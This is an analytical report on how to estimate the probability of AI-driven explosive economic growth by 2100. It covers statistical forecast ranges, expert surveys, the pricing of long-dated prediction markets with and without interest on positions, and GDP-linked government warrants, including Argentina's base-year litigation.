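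The method that treats persistence as unknown did best overall for growth, inflation and productivity, but in about a sixth of its GDP tests, fewer than 38% of outcomes fell inside the predicted range. Interest rates were harder to predict. Across all methods, the median share of outcomes inside the range was only about a third, and the best forecast was usually that rates would stay where they were.

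A larger version of the study from 2024 covers 136 data series and ten variables. For growth and other variables that tend to return to an average, the method with unknown persistence did well at 10 and 25 years, as did a simple model in which each year's value depends partly on the year before. Treating each year as independent produced ranges that were much too narrow, containing a median of 27% of outcomes at 50 years. The method with unknown persistence reached 58%, but its results varied so much between series that Lunsford and West did not consider any method well calibrated at that horizon.

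Ranges can also be too wide. When Lunsford and West excluded data from before 1919, the ranges from the method with unknown persistence captured a median of 86% of GDP outcomes. The first ten-year period forecast in this test was 1967 to 1976, so the data used to fit the models included the Depression and the Second World War, while the forecasts covered calmer decades. This may be why the ranges were too wide, although Lunsford and West do not explain the difference.

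The tests also contain less evidence than they appear to. In the 2024 version, each country's GDP data provide 53 forecasts for 50-year periods, but at most two of those periods do not overlap. Lunsford and West therefore tested 68% ranges instead of 90% or 95% ones, which would take much more history to check because outcomes outside them are rare.

### Comparison with US Social Security projections

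The US Social Security Administration, which runs the country's public pensions, makes projections 75 years ahead to judge whether it will be able to pay them. Its trustees use their judgement to set a central projection and low-cost and high-cost scenarios, but don't say how likely each is. Lunsford and West compared the 2021 projections with their own for 2021 to 2045. They chose 25 years partly because their results at 50 years were not reassuring. The table uses the best-performing method for each variable, as selected in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022), a summary by the NBER, the American research organisation that published the study.

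| Yearly average, 2021–2045 | Social Security: central projection (scenarios) | Statistical model: central forecast (68% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person | 1.6% (1.2% to 2.1%) | 1.5% (0.7% to 2.3%) |
| Productivity growth | 1.6% (1.2% to 1.9%) | 1.5% (1.0% to 2.0%) |
| Inflation | 2.4% (1.8% to 3.0%) | 2.4% (−0.4% to 5.1%) |
| Long-term interest rate | 4.1% (3.3% to 5.1%) | 1.0% (−1.7% to 3.7%) |

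The two columns are close for growth and productivity, so the trustees' scenarios for these cover roughly the middle two-thirds of the models' probability distributions. A boom or slump outside them would not be very surprising. For inflation, the models' range is more than four times as wide as the trustees'. An economist at Social Security told Lunsford and West that the trustees thought the high inflation of the 1970s and 1980s was unlikely to return. The trustees were assuming that the economy had changed permanently in some way, which a model fitted to those decades cannot capture.

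### What experts expect by 2100

*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares a survey of experts with Müller and Watson's statistical method. The survey, which Davidson cited, had a median of 2.1% a year for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100. Its standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, which implies a 68% range of 1.0% to 3.2%.

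Both the survey and the statistical method indicated much more uncertainty than climate researchers had assumed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts knew the economic history that the statistical model used. Lunsford and West also point out that Christensen and colleagues did not test their ranges on past data.

The experts could have allowed for unprecedented events, but the survey was not designed to capture their views on extreme growth. In an early presentation of the results, Christensen (2015) described combining the experts' 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles and fitting a bell curve to them. With the final figures, the 90th percentile is about 3.5% a year. The curve's probabilities for growth well above that come from its shape, not from anything the experts stated.

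A later survey, reported in *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), asked about more extreme outcomes. The researchers interviewed ten economists in 2019 and 2020, including Brynjolfsson and Gordon, who have bet against each other on American productivity. Nine of them also gave ranges for 11 quantities whose true values the researchers could look up. Six of the nine passed a statistical test of whether their ranges were accurate, compared with about a quarter of experts in similar studies.

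Rennert and colleagues combined the answers, giving more weight to experts who had done well on the test questions. The combined forecast gave a 1% chance that output per person would grow by more than 4.4% a year on average from 2020 to 2300, and a 0.5% chance that it would grow by more than 5.1%. These figures can't be used directly as probabilities for growth to 2100, because a boom lasting a few decades would raise the average over 80 years much more than the average over 280.

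### Structural change and a century of 5% growth

A common objection to statistical ranges is that they assume the economy will keep its structure. The models allow for slumps, long booms and slow drift, but they assume that future changes in growth will be of the same kind and size as past ones. Müller and Watson require yearly changes in growth to average zero and have constant variability. This excludes a steady upward trend in the growth rate, such as the acceleration that some economists see in the past 10,000 years. Müller, Stock and Watson call the growth process of the past century "a useful starting point" for projecting the next one.

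The objection matters little if AI has only a modest effect. If AI raised average growth by 0.8 percentage points, the top of the IMF's estimate, and the increase lasted until 2100, world growth per person might be 2.9% instead of 2.1%. The bell curve from Christensen and colleagues already gives a 23% chance of growth at least that high.

If output per person grew by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, except for one decade of 30% annual growth, the average would be 4.9%. An average of 5% therefore requires slightly more than one such decade, or a long period of growth at rates the world has never sustained. A 5% average is 2.6 standard deviations above the median of 2.1%, and under a normal distribution the chance of reaching it is about 0.4%.

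This figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. Müller and Watson's method often uses a Student's t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has fatter tails. With eight waves, a t distribution with the same median and 68% range gives a chance of about 1.2% for 5% growth, nearly three times as high. The two curves would do equally well in any test of 68% ranges.

Rennert and colleagues used the projections of Müller, Stock and Watson to estimate the cost of carbon emissions. In some simulations, countries grew by more than 5% a year until 2300, which would multiply output per person by more than 800,000. Rennert and colleagues thought these extremes very likely came from the model's distributional assumptions and not from the data, and noted that no country in their historical dataset had averaged more than 3% a year for 100 years. After consulting Stock, they capped the most extreme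 values, which made up less than 1% of the total in each tail. The cap is a sensible way to keep a few absurd simulations from distorting an average, but it isn't evidence against an AI boom, because it is based partly on past growth and the dispute is about whether AI could push growth beyond that range.

Data from 1870 onwards cannot show whether 0.4% is the right figure either. The absence of 5% growth over that period hardly helps to distinguish a 0.4% chance per century from a 10% chance, because two centuries in a row would pass without such growth 99% of the time in the first case and 81% of the time in the second. Adding more countries doesn't help much, because none of them had advanced AI.

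History offers some support for a low figure. Growth per person in the leading economies has stayed near 2% since 1870, even as electricity, cars and computers spread. Someone who expects AI to resemble those technologies has good reason to rely on the statistical range. But none of them could do most of the work that people do, so past growth data cannot show how a technology that could would affect the economy.

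A forecaster who takes that possibility seriously has to give it a probability from outside the model. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will change the economy enough to push average growth above 5%, and otherwise trusts the bell curve. The overall chance is then 10% + 90% × 0.4%, or about 10.4%. Almost all of that comes from the forecaster's view of AI, and using the fatter-tailed curve instead would add less than a percentage point. Davidson similarly found in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that economic considerations give no good reason to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth this century.

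## Event contracts with distant settlement dates: how accurate their prices are

Event contracts on growth could provide a probability of an AI boom, which past data cannot, but traders' money stays locked up until settlement. Traders lose almost no interest on a contract about next week, but a contract about 2036 means giving up ten years of interest, which affects the prices they will accept and whether they trade at all.

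### Why locked-up money distorts prices

Traders can buy either side of an event contract, YES or NO. YES pays $1 if the event happens, and NO pays $1 if it doesn't. A YES and a NO together cost $1. If one trader offers 20 cents for YES and another offers 80 cents for NO, the exchange holds the dollar until settlement, then pays it to the trader who was right.

The discount factor, d, is what a certain $1 at settlement is worth to a trader today. For someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, d is 0.96 if settlement is a year away, 0.82 if it is five years away and about 0.05 if it is in 2100. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives an example from Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market. In a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, NO traded at around 96 cents for months. A buyer of NO stood to earn only 4.2% for locking up money for most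 of the year, so the price was consistent with traders being almost certain that he would not return, even though it implies a 4% chance of his return when read as a probability.

The economist Werner Antweiler modeled how this affects prices in *Long-term prediction markets* (2012). Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that traders in this model join a market only if they expect to gain more than they could earn elsewhere. No trader in the model pays more than d for either side, however sure they are of winning.

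The two sides also tie up different amounts of money. Suppose everyone thinks an event has a 20% chance, and settlement is two years away. If YES costs 18 cents, a buyer expects to make 2 cents on 18, a return of 11%. If YES costs 22 cents, NO is underpriced at 78 cents, but a buyer of NO expects to make only 2 cents on 78, a return of 2.6%. The same money invested elsewhere at 4% a year would earn 8.2% by settlement. Traders will therefore correct a price that is too low but leave one that is too high. For likely events the reverse is true, so prices on both kinds of event drift towards 50%. The imbalance is greatest for very unlikely events. At a YES price of 2 cents, a bet against the event takes 49 times as much money as a bet on it.

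Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do prediction markets produce well-calibrated probability forecasts?*, reached a similar result with a different argument. They showed that when traders discount future payments, those whose beliefs are close to the market price don't trade. In a simple version, a trader who gives the event a probability q will buy YES at a price of dq or less, where d is the present value of $1 paid at settlement, and will buy NO only if the YES price is at least 1 − d(1 − q). The trader does nothing between these two prices, which are 1 − d apart. With settlement five years away and an annual discount rate of 4%, a trader who thinks the chance is 50% does nothing while the YES price is between 41 and 59 cents. For a trader who thinks it is 10%, the range is 8 to 26 cents, so the price can be more than double the trader's estimate before betting against the event is worthwhile.

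### How far ahead people will trade

A trade needs two people, and their beliefs have to differ by enough to pay both of them for waiting. Suppose an optimist gives the event a probability a and a pessimist gives it b. Both pay in full, earn no interest, hold to settlement, care only about expected profit and have the same discount factor. The optimist buys YES at price p if

p ≤ d × a

and the pessimist buys NO if

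1 − p ≤ d × (1 − b)

Adding these together removes the price:

1 ≤ d × (1 + a − b)

The gap between their probabilities, a − b, must therefore be at least 1/d − 1. The table shows this minimum gap in percentage points for three rates of return.

| Years to settlement | Value today of $1 at 4% | Gap needed at 2% | Gap needed at 4% | Gap needed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.96 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
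| 2 | $0.92 | 4 | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | $0.82 | 10 | 22 | 61 |
| 10 | $0.68 | 22 | 48 | impossible |
| 15 | $0.56 | 35 | 80 | impossible |
| 20 | $0.46 | 49 | impossible | impossible |
| 74 | $0.05 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

At an annual return of 4%, trade stops after about 18 years, the time money takes to double at that rate. A dollar paid in 18 years is worth about 50 cents today, so two traders on opposite sides, each certain of winning, would together pay no more than about $1. If settlement is further away, they would not pay the full dollar that the exchange requires. For a trader who expects 10% a year from shares, the limit is about 7 years.

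Prices can be misleading well before that limit. Suppose a contract pays $1 if explosive growth begins within ten years, and a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents to traders today. One trader thinks the chance is 50% and will pay up to 34 cents for YES. The others all think it is impossible, but they will pay at most 68 cents for NO, so they won't bet against it unless YES costs at least 32 cents. The contract trades at about 33 cents, and a newspaper could report a 33% chance of explosive growth even though all but one of the traders put it at zero.

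Some people will trade beyond these limits because they enjoy betting or want insurance against the event. The formula also assumes a dollar is equally valuable whatever happens, although people would value it less in a boom. And for a trader who can borrow cheaply instead of selling shares to place a bet, the relevant rate is the borrowing rate.

### Selling before settlement

Traders can loosen the limit by selling early. Suppose both plan to sell in a year, when the optimist expects the YES price to be A and the pessimist expects it to be B. The same steps as before show that at 4% a year, A must exceed B by at least 4 cents, whether settlement is 5 or 74 years away. Two people could therefore trade a contract on growth to 2100, provided they disagree enough about next year's price.

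Part of that price change is predictable. Gebele and Matthes point out that as settlement approaches, the price of a near-certain contract rises even if nobody's beliefs change. At a 4% annual interest rate, NO on an impossible event should cost about 82 cents five years before settlement and 85 cents a year later, so its holder can earn 4% without waiting for settlement. But the YES price has to fall from 18 to 15 cents over the same year, so the NO holder can earn that return only if somebody is willing to own YES and lose about a sixth of their money.

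Early sales also can't shorten the wait for traders as a group. Each seller needs a buyer, so someone always holds the contracts on both sides that are backed by the money the exchange is keeping. Each buyer has to consider what the next one will pay, which may have little to do with the event when settlement is distant. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), by a developer at the play-money site PlayMoney, compares such contracts to "stonks" on Manifold, another play-money site. Stonks never settle, so traders can profit from them only by guessing how other people will trade.

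An active market in growth to 2100 would thus be possible, but its price might follow opinion about AI from year to year without getting closer to the right probability. News would help to correct the price. If world growth reached 10% in 2035, traders would have good reason to raise the price at once, and early buyers could sell at a profit 65 years before settlement.

### How accurate prices have been

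Page and Clemen tested their theory on Intrade, a betting exchange that has since closed. They compared prices with outcomes in 1,787 markets, using more than 500,000 transactions. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement. More than 100 days before settlement, contracts on likely events were priced too low and those on unlikely events too high, by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points at prices of 20 and 80 cents.

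That is more than forgone interest can easily explain. At 4% a year, interest over 100 days comes to about 1%, so a contract certain to pay $1 should sell for about 99 cents. Some Intrade markets had much longer to run, and traders may have wanted a higher return or worried about whether the exchange would pay them. Misjudgement could also have contributed.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed far more trades, 292 million of them in 327,000 contracts on Polymarket and on Kalshi, an American exchange under federal regulation. Le summarised the bias in each group of trades with a slope, b, which converts a price p into the probability that fits actual outcomes:

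probability = p^b ÷ (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

A calibration slope of 1 means that prices match how often events happen, and a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 more than a month before it. At a slope of 1.32, a contract priced at 70 cents has about a 75% chance of paying out, while one priced at 10 cents has about a 5% chance and so costs about twice what it is worth.

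The slopes also varied by subject in ways that the cost of waiting can't explain. In politics the slope was already 1.48 between 12 and 24 hours before settlement, when waiting costs a trader about a hundredth of one per cent. Le suggests that committed supporters of opposing sides place large bets that cancel out and hold the price near the middle. Entertainment contracts showed no such bias, with a slope of 0.96 more than a month before settlement.

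Financial contracts, which include those on economic indicators, are the closest to contracts on GDP. Their slope more than a month ahead was 1.20, so a price of 10 cents would correspond to a probability of about 7%. But Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where a contract on explosive growth in the next few years might well trade.

Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the cost of waiting from errors of judgement. They collected Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days and had not fallen sharply afterwards. For each length of time left until settlement, they took the highest prices, where traders had the least doubt about the outcome, and treated the remaining gap below $1 as the discount for waiting. By this measure, traders demanded an average return of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly Gebele and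 Matthes defined the highest prices.

They then checked how much of the bias this discount explained, using 154,298 daily prices of at least 90 cents from 4,273 markets. Before any adjustment, underpricing grew by about 1.7 cents for every additional 100 days to settlement. Dividing each price by the estimated discount factor removed 48% to 88% of this increase. The result held when they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to another.

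The upper end of that range is probably too high. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that if traders still had some doubt about the outcomes, part of the estimated discount reflected that doubt. They also excluded markets in which a high price later collapsed, which would remove some cases where a 95-cent contract turned out to be worthless and so make high prices look more underpriced than they were.

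The adjustment improved the accuracy of prices in general much less. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it reduced one measure of calibration error by only 20%. One likely reason is that the same discount can't apply to both sides of a contract. If traders marked both YES and NO down by 10%, a pair would cost 90 cents, and anyone who could exchange a pair for $1 would buy as many as possible. So if the likely side is underpriced, the unlikely side must be overpriced, and dividing every price by d moves the unlikely side's price in the wrong direction.

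In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a much more favourable result in PNAS. They examined about a million settled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, according to the summary that the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the study, adds that forecasts become well calibrated early, while information is still scarce.

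This result is compatible with Le's. Dickerson and colleagues also found systematic errors in some important subject areas, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. Long questions also have little influence on an average over a million. The Polymarket contracts that Gebele and Matthes studied all ran for at least two weeks, but even there, nearly five times as many daily prices came from the last 30 days before settlement as from more than 180 days before it.

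A market's forecasts can also be well calibrated but useless. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker 2026) gives the example of a market that puts every sports team's chance of winning at 50%. Half of all teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its prices don't help anyone predict which team will win. Similarly, a market that gave AI a 2% chance of causing a boom in each decade could be well calibrated over many centuries without identifying the decade of the boom.

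### Interest on positions

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 for selected long-dated markets. In February 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.25% a year and Polymarket 4%. The exchanges pay interest on the current market value of a position, so a trader who buys at 50 cents earns half as much interest once the price falls to 25 cents.

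A YES and a NO are still worth $1 together, so the two sides share a fixed amount of interest. If the exchange pays a rate i and traders could earn r elsewhere, the gap they need between their probabilities falls to

(1/d − 1) × (1 − i/r)

When i equals r, the required gap is zero at any horizon. If traders could earn 4% elsewhere and the exchange pays 3.25%, the gap for a five-year contract falls from 22 points to 4. The remaining difference of 0.75 percentage points still accumulates, so no gap is wide enough after about 47 years. If traders could instead earn 10% on shares, interest of 4% reduces the five-year gap only from 61 points to 37 and extends the limit from about 7 years to 10. Comparing the contract with shares slightly overstates its disadvantage, because part of the return on shares compensates for the risk of a crash.

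Evidence from real markets is limited. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stayed closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, especially when settlement was far away. Interest should have this effect, but the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules. Polymarket pays interest on only some markets, which could do some harm. A trader who buys both YES and NO in a market that pays 4% earns the interest without betting on the outcome, so markets that don't pay it have to offer a better return to attract money.

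To isolate the effect of interest, Maresca simulated a market in which ten AI traders, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, each had $10,000. Maresca told half of them to have a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. The event they traded on had a true probability of either 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability. After ten rounds of trading, they could invest their remaining cash in a safe asset or a riskier one. Over two years, the safe asset paid 8% and the riskier one 20% on average. Settlement was either four days or two years away, and positions either earned interest or did not. Maresca ran each of the four combinations 100 times.

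| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 75% | 17% | 74% | 62% |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 points. Interest cut that increase to 0.12 points. By contrast, a version of Antweiler's model adapted to the experiment predicted that an event with a 5% chance would trade at about 11 cents, an error of around 6 points. The longer wait affected participation much more than accuracy, and interest reversed most of that effect.

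Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the distortion, partly because distant events are more uncertain in real markets. But uncertainty alone is a weak explanation, because Page and Clemen compared prices with how often events happened, and these should still match if traders allow correctly for their uncertainty.

The behaviour of the AI traders may better explain the small effect. With 8% available elsewhere, the no-trade formula requires two traders' probabilities to differ by 8 points before they trade. Their private information would typically have left the most optimistic and most pessimistic of the ten only about 5 points apart. They should therefore have ended up with no money in two-year contracts that paid no interest, but they kept 17% of their wealth there. As a group, they accepted a worse return than the safe investment offered. Real traders on Polymarket seem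 less willing to do this, since they demanded 3% to 7% a year to hold contracts that were almost certain to pay.

The estimate of 0.72 points also depends on using the price of the last trade. When Maresca used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, the effect on the final price was 0.40 points and no longer statistically significant. After pilot runs, Maresca dropped traders with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely entered the market, but a real market might lose such people as the horizon lengthens. Nothing happened in the simulation between the end of trading and settlement, so it does not show how interest affects people who plan to sell early.

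More participation does not necessarily make prices more accurate. Decker tested this on Polymarket, using public records of which traders won money and where they bet next. Winners tend to bet their gains in the kinds of market they already trade in, so luck in one market brings extra money into others. This extra money had no effect on prices or accuracy in the short run. Decker thinks the prospect of a larger market could still attract better forecasters over time. Long-dated markets may need such forecasters, since a Kalshi market due to settle in 2030 had attracted only a few thousand dollars when *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* described it in 2024.

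### Shares as collateral and early release of money

Even traders who earn full interest on their money miss out on stock market returns. In an essay quoted in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige Signals to Fulfill Their Mission*, Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that this is one reason savers avoid prediction markets. Shareholders as a group can expect to get richer, whereas one trader's gain on an event contract is another's loss, and the exchange takes a fee.

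An exchange could address this by accepting index fund shares as collateral. If YES cost 20 cents, the optimist would put in $20 of shares and the pessimist $80, and the winner would receive all the shares at settlement, plus any dividends and growth. Neither side would give up the return on shares by waiting, so in principle the gap in beliefs needed to make a trade worthwhile would be zero, even for a contract settling in 2100.

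However, the price would no longer be a simple probability when the event itself affects share prices. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI boom that would make the fund worth ten times as much as it would be otherwise. A bet on the boom pays out in shares exactly when they are most valuable. Someone who cared only about expected dollars would pay up to

(0.1 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 53%

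of the combined holding for it. A dollar is worth less to people in a boom, which would bring the price down again by an unknown amount. Collateral in shares would therefore suit a contract on an election much better than one on growth.

The exchange could also fail before a contract settles. If there is a 1% chance each year that it fails and loses the collateral, it has a 48% chance of lasting until 2100. Even with shares as collateral, that risk alone would stop two people who are each certain of winning from trading contracts that settle more than 69 years ahead.

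Another remedy is to release money that is no longer at risk. Polymarket does this in some markets with several possible outcomes, only one of which can happen. In a market that divides average growth into five ranges, a trader who holds one NO contract on each of four ranges is certain to receive at least $3, because at most one of those contracts can lose. The exchange can immediately exchange the four contracts for $3 in cash and a YES contract on the fifth range, which pays another $1 if growth falls in that range.

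Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in these markets traded closer to $1 than those in ordinary markets, and closer still when there were more outcomes. Dividing a growth question into ranges could therefore reduce the distortion, but it doesn't help with the money still at risk, and fees can cancel out the benefit.

### How far ahead the evidence reaches

The large studies of real prices each put their most distant contracts into a single open-ended group, starting at 100 days before settlement for Page and Clemen, one month for Le and 180 days for Gebele and Matthes. Some of those contracts had years to run, but none of the studies gives a separate result for horizons of, say, five years. Tests of economic contracts cover even shorter horizons. According to *Can prediction markets predict?*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) found that, over the six months before each Federal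 Reserve interest rate decision, Kalshi's prices predicted the decision better than futures markets did. Kalshi did less well on unemployment and on inflation excluding food and energy.

Forecasting platforms, which don't lock up anyone's money, offer little more evidence. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used data from Metaculus and PredictionBook and noted that there were few public, scored forecasts for more than about a year ahead. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* used the same two sites and found that forecasts on a given question improved as its settlement date approached, but that questions with longer horizons were not clearly harder than those with short ones. The comparison between questions is only weak evidence that a longer horizon doesn't reduce accuracy, because people may ask long-range questions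 only when they think someone can answer them.

A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that the best forecasters could tell which events would happen as well from 300 days away as ordinary forecasters could from 60. Developers of AI forecasters can test them on past events by giving them only the information available at the time. This works poorly for forecasts spanning decades, because recent training text describes how the last few decades turned out.

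Event contracts are therefore well tested only up to a limit somewhere between six months and a year before settlement. A contract that runs for several years, such as Kalshi's on American productivity, is outside that range, and 2100 is at least 74 times as far away as the limit. Even modest extrapolation can fail. When Maresca extended Page and Clemen's statistical model to two years, the model implied errors of more than 30 percentage points for events with true probabilities of 5% and 95%, which Maresca considered implausible.

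The evidence for calibration at six months also comes from particular kinds of question, such as elections, sports results and interest rate decisions. These recur, so traders who misjudge them lose money and can learn from it. Nobody will have that experience with average growth to 2100. Better evidence on horizons of a few years should arrive slowly, since no five-year Kalshi contract that has paid interest throughout can settle before October 2029.

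## Government securities that pay out when GDP grows

A few governments have issued securities that pay more when their economies do well, and investors could trade these for decades before they expired. Most were issued during debt crises, when a government that could not repay its bonds offered creditors new bonds worth less, plus a GDP-linked security, or "GDP warrant", that would make up some of the loss if the economy grew strongly. The best-known issuers are Argentina (2005), Greece (2012) and Ukraine (2015).

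Argentina's securities came from a disagreement about growth. According to a former official's evidence in the High Court case *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), the government expected long-run growth of 3% a year, while some creditors expected 4.5% or 5%. The government based its new bonds on its own forecast and promised creditors extra payments if growth turned out higher.

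### Terms of the three securities

Payments depend on the security's notional amount, a face value that the government never repays. Some of the terms use nominal GDP, which is GDP without adjustment for inflation.

| | Argentina | Greece | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original or extended end date | 2035 | 2042 | 2041 |
| Conditions for a payment | Real GDP above a scheduled level, and growth above the schedule's rate (3% from 2015) | Nominal GDP above a set level, and real growth positive and above a target | Real growth above 3%, and GDP above a minimum |
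| Yearly payment | 5% of the GDP above the scheduled level, divided among holders | 1.5 times the growth above target, as a percentage of notional | 15% of the value of growth between 3% and 4%, plus 40% of the value of growth above 4% |
| Cap | 48% of notional over the whole life | 1% of notional a year | A share of GDP, in the early years only |
| Latest position | Still outstanding, with lawsuits over payments | Bought back in May 2025 | Exchanged for ordinary bonds in December 2025 |

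Argentina had paid out about $10 billion by 2023, according to the High Court. It paid nothing for 2009 and 2012, when growth was too low.

Greece's securities had a notional value of more than €61 billion, the largest such issue by any government. Dnews' *Greece's "Silent Heroes" Secure Win in Debt-Crisis Court Case* reports that officials feared payments of up to €350 million a year from 2027 to 2042. Greece used an option in the contract to buy back the whole issue for about €155 million. Some investors objected to the price, but the High Court upheld it in *Hellenic Republic v Wilmington* on 6 May 2026. Reuters' *Greece wins UK ruling on debt warrants buyback over creditor opposition* (2026) reported that the ruling could still be appealed.

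Holders of 99% of Ukraine's GDP-linked warrants agreed to exchange a notional $2.6 billion for new bonds with a face value of about $3.5 billion. Ukraine's Ministry of Finance estimated in *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants* that payments on the warrants from 2025 to 2041 could have reached $6 billion to $20 billion, depending on growth. The finance minister, Serhiy Marchenko, called the warrants "a toxic instrument", according to the Financial Express.

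### What a year of 15% growth would pay

The Argentine schedule sets real GDP at 564.0 billion pesos for 2027 and 580.9 billion for 2028, in 1993 prices. The table shows how much holders would share for 2028 if actual GDP in 2027 were 5% above the schedule, at 592.2 billion. The amounts are before conversion into current prices and the currency of the holders' securities.

| Growth in 2028 | GDP in 2028 (billion pesos) | GDP above schedule | Amount for holders (5%) |
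|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 604.0 | 23.1 | 0 (growth too low) |
| 4% | 615.9 | 35.0 | 1.75 |
| 15% | 681.0 | 100.1 | 5.0 |

A year of 15% growth would therefore pay 2.9 times as much as an ordinary year of 4% growth. If the boom continued, payments would keep rising, because the formula uses the gap between the level of GDP and the schedule, but they would soon reach the lifetime cap. If the payment for a 4% year were 3% of notional, three years of 15% growth would pay about 9%, 16% and 24%. Those add up to slightly more than the 48% cap, so holders would receive nothing for a fourth year. If the securities had already made payments before the boom, they would reach the cap even sooner.

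The securities could also pay nothing during a boom. If GDP in 2027 were 15% below the schedule, growth of 15% would bring it to only 551.3 billion pesos in 2028, below the required level.

The Greek and Ukrainian formulas would have treated a boom very differently. By the 2020s Greece's growth target was about 2%, so growth of 2.7% was enough for the maximum payment, provided nominal GDP was high enough. Growth of 15% would have paid no more. In Ukraine, once the early cap had lapsed, growth of 4% would have cost the government about 0.15% of GDP, while growth of 15% would have cost it

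15% × 1% + 40% × 11% = 4.55% of GDP

or about 30 times as much. Of the three, only Ukraine's securities would have given investors a large and uncapped gain from an AI boom, and Ukraine has now cancelled them.

### The dispute over Argentina's base year

Statisticians calculate real GDP using the prices and methods of a chosen base year. Under international guidelines, they should update the base year every five to ten years, because an old one gives the wrong weight to industries that have since grown or shrunk and can miss new products. Argentina used 1993 as its base year until it published its figures for 2013, when it switched to 2004.

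The change affected growth rates as well as the level of GDP. *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Court of Appeal, 2024) gives the example of 2008, when the economy grew by 6.76% on the 1993 basis but 3.10% on the 2004 basis. Argentina reported growth of 2.93% for 2013 on the 2004 basis. The payment schedule required more than 3.22%, so the government announced in December 2014 that it owed nothing for 2013.

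The contract did allow for a change of base year. It required the scheduled figure for each year to be multiplied by

GDP on the new basis ÷ GDP on the 1993 basis

Argentina argued that it should calculate this fraction once, using the figures for 2012, and apply it to every year in the schedule. The schedule's growth rates would then stay the same, including the 3.22% for 2013. Four investment funds sued in London, arguing that Argentina had to recalculate the fraction each year from that year's GDP.

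The funds' reading has a surprising result. Suppose that GDP is N on the new basis and O on the 1993 basis, and that the original schedule requires S. The condition for the level of GDP becomes

N > S × (N ÷ O)

N cancels out, leaving O > S. It also cancels out of the growth condition. Payments therefore depend on GDP measured by 1993 methods until the securities expire, whatever methods Argentina uses for its official statistics.

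Argentina's lawyers said that no sensible investor would want payments to depend on an old statistical series. Experts on both sides agreed that no statistical agency had ever kept an old series going for such a purpose, and by 2034 the methods would be four decades out of date. The funds replied that Argentina's reading of the contract would let the government influence what it owed by choosing when to change the base year. Both courts sided with the funds and ordered Argentina to pay holders about €1.3 billion for 2013. The Court of Appeal accepted that Argentina's version would also have been a reasonable bargain, but found that the contract clearly described the funds' version.

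The funds had accused Argentina of bad faith, but they won on the wording alone, and the judges did not decide whether it had manipulated its figures. Argentina also had a legitimate reason for the change, since the IMF thought its old methods overstated GDP and had been pressing it to update them. A growth contract can go wrong without dishonesty if two defensible ways of measuring GDP give results on opposite sides of a threshold.

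The Court of Appeal gave computers, mobile phones and online commerce as examples of changes that call for updated methods of measuring GDP. AI services could make the old methods even more outdated, and a security tied to 1993 methods might miss much of the value of these services.

The funds have won in court but have not collected most of their money. They received a €313 million guarantee that Argentina had deposited in order to appeal. In February, Infobae's *La Justicia británica ordenó a la Argentina revelar activos* (2026) reported that Argentina's lawyers put the remaining debt at about €1 billion. In March, *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026), by the funds' law firm Quinn Emanuel, put it at €1.6 billion with interest. In April, a London court ordered Lloyds Bank to freeze any Argentine state assets it held until a hearing later that month,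 according to Infobae's *Caso cupón PBI* (2026).

The funds have also claimed another €1.58 billion for 2017, 2021 and 2022. Argentina has published GDP on the 1993 basis for later years, but the funds say its figures start 12.5% below the level the court found for 2013. Argentina's lawyers told La Nación that they did not expect a quick decision (*Una nueva demanda por 1580 millones de euros*). In June 2026 Argentina settled with another group of creditors, which removed an obstacle to talks about the unpaid judgment, according to *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (Maza 2026).

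Investors brought a parallel case in New York, where Judge Loretta Preska ruled for Argentina. MDZ's *Argentina perdió en Reino Unido y podría enfrentar embargos* reported in May 2026 that an appeal was pending. The dollar and euro securities had the same payment terms, so an investor who predicted Argentina's growth perfectly could still have won or lost depending on which country's law applied.

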